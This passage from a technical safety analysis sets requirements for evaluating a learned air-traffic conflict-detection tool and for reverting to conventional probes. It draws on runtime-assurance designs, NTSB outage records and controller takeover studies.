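The FAA says SMART helped reroute 180 flights over 50 days, or fewer than four a day, and saved each an average of 10 minutes and nearly 80 gallons of fuel. The savings total 30 hours and about 14,000 gallons. They are estimates because nobody could observe how long the flights would have taken on their original routes, just as nobody can observe what would have happened if a controller had not acted on an alert. The FAA did not explain in its announcement how the savings were estimated.

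The results also do not measure harm. A reroute that helps one flight may add traffic to an already busy sector, and an average saving per flight would not show this. Even if the FAA had looked for such effects and found none in 180 reroutes, that would support only the conclusion that they occur in fewer than 1.7 per cent of reroutes.

There is a reasonable case for moving faster with SMART than with a conflict probe. Several people review each recommendation, a bad one usually costs time and fuel, and controllers still separate the aircraft. But the lawmakers' questions about measures of success have the same force for both, because an evaluation without a stated pass mark cannot fail. For the constructed sector, the answer has to exist before stage 6 begins:

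C-34: Before limited use, the centre must fix in writing its length, the measures, the pass limits and the person who will judge the results. Controllers elsewhere must not receive the tool until that person has found that it met the limits over the full period. [UA-1, UA-3, UA-5]

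## Setting requirements for reversion to conventional tools

C-33 requires that someone on duty always be able to restrict the learned tool. In the constructed sector, that person is the operational supervisor, who can switch the sector to a conventional probe or to unaided work. Switching changes which conflicts controllers are told about, so it can be unsafe in the same ways as any other control action. The table lists these unsafe reversions as UR-1 to UR-6.

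| Type | Unsafe reversion, with its context | Hazards |
|---|---|---|
| Not done | UR-1: The supervisor leaves the learned tool in use when it misses conflicts that the conventional probe would report. | H-1 |
| Done needlessly | UR-2: The supervisor reverts when the learned tool is working properly and the conventional probe misses more conflicts. | H-1, H-3 |
| Too late | UR-3: The supervisor does not revert until a conflict that the learned tool missed is too close for controllers to solve normally. | H-1 |
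| At the wrong moment | UR-4: The supervisor reverts when the sector holds more aircraft than its controllers can check during the change. | H-1 |
| Undone too soon | UR-5: The supervisor returns to the learned tool when its fault is still present. | H-1 |
| Repeated | UR-6: The display changes from one tool to the other and back when a pair needs an instruction. | H-1 |

UR-2 is easy to overlook because reversion sounds like the cautious choice. But if the learned tool detects 19 of the constructed day's 20 conflicts and the conventional probe detects 17, each day of needless reversion adds two missed conflicts.

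Preventing UR-3 can cause UR-4, because the fault may appear when traffic is heaviest. A centre can avoid most of this dilemma by adding the conventional probe's alerts to the display immediately and removing the learned tool's alerts later, when traffic allows.

### Choosing the trigger and the extent

A software monitor can trigger a reversion within seconds but will sometimes do so unnecessarily. Automatic switching therefore suits faults that software can establish quickly, such as a predictor that has stopped updating. A slow rise in prediction error is better left to a supervisor, who needs minutes but can weigh the evidence. Controllers are the first to notice odd alerts, but they cannot see the conflicts that the tool misses.

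The smallest reversion covers one aircraft. At Maastricht, the six-minute conflict alert normally predicts each flight along its cleared route. If a flight leaves that route or flies an assigned heading, the tool extends its present track instead, as de Rooij and colleagues describe. The flight stays in the conflict check, unlike in EUROCONTROL's 2001 design. However, some pairs of flights then combine two kinds of prediction, and calibration tests of the learned tool do not cover those pairs.

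Reverting one traffic flow makes sense when the errors are confined to it, as in LS-8. A software fault or a bad data feed usually calls for reverting the whole sector.

Repeated switching happens when the same limit triggers both reversion and return. Suppose a sector reverts to the conventional probe when more than 10 per cent of aircraft lack a radar position, and returns to the learned tool when the share falls below 10 per cent. If the share alternates between 9 and 11 per cent every minute, the sector changes tools 60 times an hour. If the sector returns only after the share has stayed below 5 per cent for 30 minutes, it reverts once and stays on the conventional probe. However, controllers then have to use this less accurate probe for at least half an hour after every brief fault.

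### Runtime assurance and what it needs

In a runtime-assurance design, a simpler, trusted function takes over from a complex one when a monitor detects trouble. The best-known version is the Simplex architecture, which engineers first proposed for testing new control software safely, according to *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025). *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021) describes its protective parts: a backup that continuously computes a safe response, a monitor that checks for approaching violations of safety limits, and decision logic that selects which output to use.

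ASTM's *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Behavior of Aircraft Systems* (2021) offers this as an alternative to proving a complex function safe during design. The protective parts must reach the level of assurance that the safety assessment sets, while the complex function remains unverified. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) explains that the aim is to limit the complex function's authority to periods when its assumptions hold.

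The conventional tool also has to take over early enough. *Certified Control* (2021) defines a "recovery region" as the set of states from which the trusted function can always keep the system safe. For a conflict probe, this region depends on the controllers as well as the software, because it contains the traffic situations in which controllers still have time to receive a conventional alert, choose a remedy and see the aircraft carry it out.

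Using a monitor to trigger reversion works poorly for a conflict probe. An autopilot's monitor can detect the aircraft approaching a limit, but a conflict probe gives the same output when it misses a conflict as when there is none. A monitor can detect bad inputs or growing average errors, but it may not detect that the probe is wrong about a particular pair of aircraft.

The fallback is also less trustworthy than the design requires. *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (2021) notes that a provably safe fallback can be difficult to build even for automatic control. A conventional probe misses conflicts too, and it relies on people to act on its output.

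The Black-Box design needs no trusted fallback because it checks more at each step and stores backup commands from earlier steps. A conflict probe might do something similar by checking every pair that the learned tool marks as clear against all the climb rates the aircraft could fly. If B can climb at anything from 500 to 2,500 feet a minute, this check flags its pair, because rates between 914 and 1,546 are dangerous. But it would also flag most other climbs through crossing traffic, and controllers would again have to check nearly all of them. At a five-minute horizon, reversion therefore replaces one set of errors with another and cannot guarantee separation.

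### Whether the fallback is independent

The fallback must not fail from the same cause as the learned tool. *Synergistic Simplex* (2026) explains that duplicate systems remain vulnerable to shared design faults, and that using different algorithms or sensors reduces this risk. According to *GURU* (2026), the main common-cause concern in nuclear plants is software faults present in every identical copy. The previous version of a learned tool is therefore a good fallback after a bad update (LS-13) but a poor one for LS-1, because developers trained both versions on much the same kind of recordings.

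STCA is only partly separate from the centre's other software. It has its own alerting logic, but EUROCONTROL's diagram of the system shows that it gets all its data from that software. It also needs height reports from each aircraft's transponder. The table compares the three tools in the constructed encounter.

| Cause | Learned tool | Conventional probe | STCA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training on traffic that controllers had separated (LS-1) | Misses the conflict | Works | Works |
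| Clearance not entered (LS-2) | Misses the conflict | Misses the conflict | Works from the track, but may alert late if it uses the entered level |
| Unusually heavy aircraft (LS-10) | Misses the conflict at first | May miss it at first, because it assumes a standard mass | Works |
| False satellite position with no radar check (LS-11) | Misses the conflict | Misses the conflict | Misses the conflict |
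| Display failure | No alert appears | No alert appears | No alert appears |

Working unaided does not protect controllers from false aircraft positions either, because the same display shows them. Asking the pilots may not help if their instruments also show the false position.

Misses with a shared cause can far outnumber those that coincide by chance, even when shared causes are few. Suppose the learned tool misses 1 per cent of conflicts and the conventional probe misses 5 per cent. If their misses were independent, both tools would miss the same five conflicts in every 10,000. But if missing clearances cause both to miss the same 30, the joint total rises to about 33. Multiplying the two miss rates in a safety argument would then understate the joint miss rate by a factor of more than six.

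### The 2002 rules for switching off the probe

Daouk's analysis of EUROCONTROL's medium-term probe, MTCD, contains four rules that bear on reversion:

- If controllers observe incorrect or inconvenient behaviour, such as frequent false alarms, they turn the probe off.
- In an emergency or other unforeseen event, they do not use it.
- If the displays disagree, they use the safety nets' data.
- The probe has no information about the existence of the safety nets.

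There is a good case for leaving the first rule to the controller, who is responsible for separation and notices useless alerts before anyone else. An alert that distracts a controller during a read-back does harm within seconds, before a supervisor could review it. Daouk also starts from the principle that the human has final authority over the use of the tool.

However, controllers can count false alerts but not the conflicts that the probe misses, so they would judge it without knowing its miss rate. On the constructed day, turning the probe off removes 50 false alerts and 19 true ones. With a separate switch at each position, the planning controller might rely on alerts that the tactical controller has turned off, and the next shift might not notice that they are off. Alerts are also most annoying in heavy traffic, when losing the true ones is most dangerous.

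The argument against is stronger today, because controllers no longer have to choose between the probe and no probe. They can silence a single alert under C-13 and ask the supervisor to revert from the learned tool's alerts to conventional ones. Analysts can then investigate what went wrong.

The second rule is too broad. Daouk reasons that unpredictable traffic makes tools based on trajectory prediction almost impossible to use. This is true of the aircraft in difficulty, but the others are probably still following their clearances. Controllers dealing with an emergency also have the least time to check those other aircraft themselves. A narrower rule would switch only the aircraft in difficulty to a simple projection with a wide margin and keep the rest in the normal check.

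Daouk justifies the third rule by noting that the safety nets use only radar data and look no more than two minutes ahead. The point about radar data is weaker for a modern STCA that also uses flight data. The short look-ahead means that the rule should apply only when STCA alerts and the probe does not, in which case the controller should act on the STCA alert. If the probe alerts three minutes before A and B lose separation, STCA does not alert because the conflict is beyond its horizon, and a controller who preferred STCA would dismiss a valid warning.

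The fourth rule is worth keeping and extending. A probe that received STCA's alerts could leave some conflicts for STCA to detect. A learned tool that took those alerts as input could learn to predict the controller's response, as in LS-12. The monitor required by C-32 can still compare the two systems because it is separate from both.

### What happens when people take over

The NTSB's *Air Traffic Control Equipment Outages* (1996) describes the best documented reversions. On 17 May 1995 the main computer system at the Chicago en-route centre failed while controllers were handling about 450 aircraft. They switched to a backup system with fewer functions, and the FAA stopped all departures bound for the centre's airspace. The main system returned after 65 minutes, and traffic was normal about 20 minutes later. No controller reported a loss of separation, but the weather was good and a traffic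 peak had just ended.

A second Chicago outage, on 8 September, is a real case of UR-5. It came in a busy period and lasted eight minutes. The screen showed which system was active, but none of the controllers interviewed by investigators remembered seeing this. When the main system briefly returned, a supervisor told one sector to go back to it. The main system failed again, and a controller had to start rebuilding the flight data a second time. The NTSB concluded that the controllers should have stayed on the backup until technicians had fully restored and certified the main system.

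Controllers also lacked practice. It was mainly those on midnight shifts who used the most limited backup mode, during planned maintenance. During one planned outage, two experienced controllers learned from a colleague that a function they thought was unavailable still worked. Practising at night familiarises controllers with the buttons but doesn't prepare them for the workload of a sudden switch to backup at noon.

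The NTSB's partial list of eleven major outages between September 1994 and September 1995 includes only one operational error. Those outages removed far more than a conflict probe, so the record is reassuring about losing the probe alone, although the FAA often reduced traffic during the outages. In a more serious case in 1987, the Denver centre was working heavy traffic on the backup system, which had no conflict alert, when an airliner and a military aircraft passed within 1,000 feet of each other at the same level. Investigators named the missing alert and excessive workload among the factors.

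In an experiment on losing the traffic picture, described in *Situation Awareness Prompts*, Kim, Borst and Mulder (2022) had eight university staff and students supervise a fully automated sector for 7 or 29 minutes. When an alarm sounded, the participants had to take manual control of about 12 aircraft and solve four conflicts. Their reported workload jumped, but no aircraft lost separation. The jump was smaller when the researchers had asked them during the automated phase how the traffic would develop, but their control was no better.

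Kim and colleagues' study was an easy test of takeover because all the aircraft flew at one level, the participants knew that the automation might fail, and an alarm alerted them when it did. The National Research Council's *The Future of Air Traffic Control* (1998) points out that people may not notice gradual failures. A learned tool fails gradually when it drifts out of date. However, controllers with a conflict probe still talk to every aircraft, so they should keep more of the traffic picture than the study's participants did.

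A single automation failure may not make controllers more careful. A researcher quoted by General Aviation News (2009) expected them to be more cautious after a failure, but those who had worked with more automation were still slower to detect the next one. Shorrock and Straeter (2004) likewise warn in *Managing System Disturbances in ATM* that people tend to monitor automation less reliably as it becomes more reliable.

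No one knows how quickly controllers lose the skill of finding conflicts unaided. The National Research Council considers some loss from disuse almost certain but says its size in air traffic control is not well known. A centre therefore has to measure the loss among its own controllers to decide how often to hold drills.

### From the monitor's alarm to a full traffic picture

Suppose a monitor trips at the start of the constructed encounter. B is climbing at 1,200 feet a minute, the learned tool gives no alert, and the conventional probe predicts the climb correctly. B passes FL 340 after 4 minutes 10 seconds, and the aircraft lose separation after 4 minutes 32 seconds.

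Two of the times come from observations. Allendoerfer and colleagues found that American controllers took a median of 88 seconds to give an instruction after a short-term alert. De Rooij and colleagues report that a controller taking over a position at Maastricht needs at most one or two minutes to form an initial picture of the traffic. The other times are placeholders: two minutes for the supervisor to decide, ten seconds for the display to change, another minute to start a conventional probe that was not already running, and, as before, 30 seconds for the pilots and aircraft.

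| Event (minutes:seconds) | Automatic switch, probe running | Supervisor decides, probe running | Supervisor decides, cold start |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monitor trips | 0:00 | 0:00 | 0:00 |
| Reversion begins | 0:00 | 2:00 | 2:00 |
| Conventional alert appears | 0:10 | 2:10 | 3:10 |
| Controller tells B to stop at FL 340 | 1:38 | 3:38 | 4:38 |
| B levels off | 2:08 | 4:08 | Too late |
| Controllers have a traffic picture | 2:10 | 4:10 | 4:10 |

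With a cold start, the instruction comes six seconds after the loss of separation. If the probe is already running, the supervisor's decision leaves two seconds to spare, but this assumes a median response time, and half of all responses take longer. The National Research Council warns that median and worst-case response times can lead to very different conclusions. An automatic switch leaves two minutes for slower responses.

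The last row may be optimistic. At Maastricht, the departing controller briefs the new one, but nobody can give such a briefing after a tool fails, although controllers already working the sector know some of the traffic. If the conventional probe also misses the conflict, they may not check A and B until 4 minutes 10 seconds, when it is too late to stop B at FL 340.

The scan also limits how much traffic they can handle. If *n* aircraft each need *s* seconds of attention every minute and the controller can spend a share *f* of the time scanning, then

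$$n\,s\le 60f$$

With two seconds for each aircraft and half the time left for scanning, the limit is 15 aircraft. Climbing aircraft need longer checks. If five are climbing and each needs four seconds, there is time for only five others, so the limit falls to ten. FAA research into operational errors supports the general point, finding that both the number of aircraft and controllers' workload were related to how well controllers could report the traffic situation.

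Reducing traffic after the alarm takes too long. If the sector holds 20 aircraft and one leaves every minute, getting down to 15 aircraft takes five minutes even if no more enter. If flights already on their way keep the number level for the first ten minutes, it takes 15 minutes. The load must therefore be within the limit before the monitor trips, or the sector needs more people.

With 20 aircraft in level flight, the planning controller could scan five and leave 15 to the tactical controller. Someone else would then have to coordinate with neighbouring sectors, as a controller who was not working a position did in the second Chicago outage.

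### Requirements for reversion and return

The analysis adds two loss scenarios, both of which can make a correct decision to revert ineffective:

LS-16: The display changes tools, but controllers do not notice and continue to rely on the functions of the previous one. [CA-1]

LS-17: The fault that led to the reversion also defeats the conventional probe or STCA. [CA-1]

The numbers below are placeholders for the constructed sector, as before.

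C-35: The conventional probe must run on live data whenever the learned tool is in use. When a monitor finds that the learned tool has stopped updating or has bad inputs, the display must add the conventional alerts within ten seconds, without waiting for the supervisor. [UR-1, UR-3]

C-36: Only the supervisor may remove the learned tool's alerts from a sector. Whenever the display changes tools, every existing alert must stay until the aircraft have passed or a controller has dealt with it. [UR-2, UR-4; UA-8]

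C-37: The absence of an STCA alert must never remove or downgrade a probe alert, and the learned tool must not receive STCA alerts as an input. [LS-12; CA-11]

C-38: Testers must feed each shared fault, including a missing clearance and a false position, to the learned tool, the conventional probe and STCA together. A safety argument must not count any layer that the fault defeats. [LS-17]

C-39: One minute after an unannounced change of tool in simulated peak traffic, controllers must correctly state which tool is active and which functions they have lost in at least 95 per cent of 200 trials. [LS-16]

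A small label at the top of the screen would probably fail C-39, as it did in Chicago. *Autonomy Degradation Workspace* proposes that automation announce its own degradation, with detail and timing suited to each person's role. The tactical controller might see "conventional alerts only", while the supervisor would also see the cause.

C-40: The centre must keep the sector at or below 15 aircraft, or ten when five or more are climbing or descending. It may plan for up to 20 level aircraft only if a third controller can start coordinating within two minutes of a reversion. [UR-4]

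C-41: Every controller must complete an unannounced reversion drill in simulated peak traffic at least every three months. Each drill must include the return to the learned tool and a slow climb that the conventional probe misses. If controllers find fewer of these conflicts in time as the months since their last drill increase, the centre must shorten the interval. [CA-1, UR-4]

The NTSB similarly recommended simulator training in switching to the backup and back. A centre needs 59 independent drills without a failure to show, with 95 per cent confidence, that the success rate is above 95 per cent.

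C-42: The supervisor may return a sector or flow to the learned tool only when:

- analysts have found the cause, and technicians have corrected it;
- the corrected tool has met its limits in silent running for at least 30 minutes after a data fault, or over at least 100 flights after a rise in prediction error;
- any new version has passed the tests in C-29;
- the sector is within the limits in C-40, and both controllers have confirmed that they are ready. [UR-5, UR-6]

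The 100 flights are enough to detect the fuel-load error in the earlier monitoring example. They give the average a standard error of 5 seconds, so a remaining shift of 16 seconds would be easy to see. Collecting them would take more than four days in a flow with one flight an hour. The centre should keep that flow on the conventional probe until then, even if the learned tool seems to have recovered after the first few flights.
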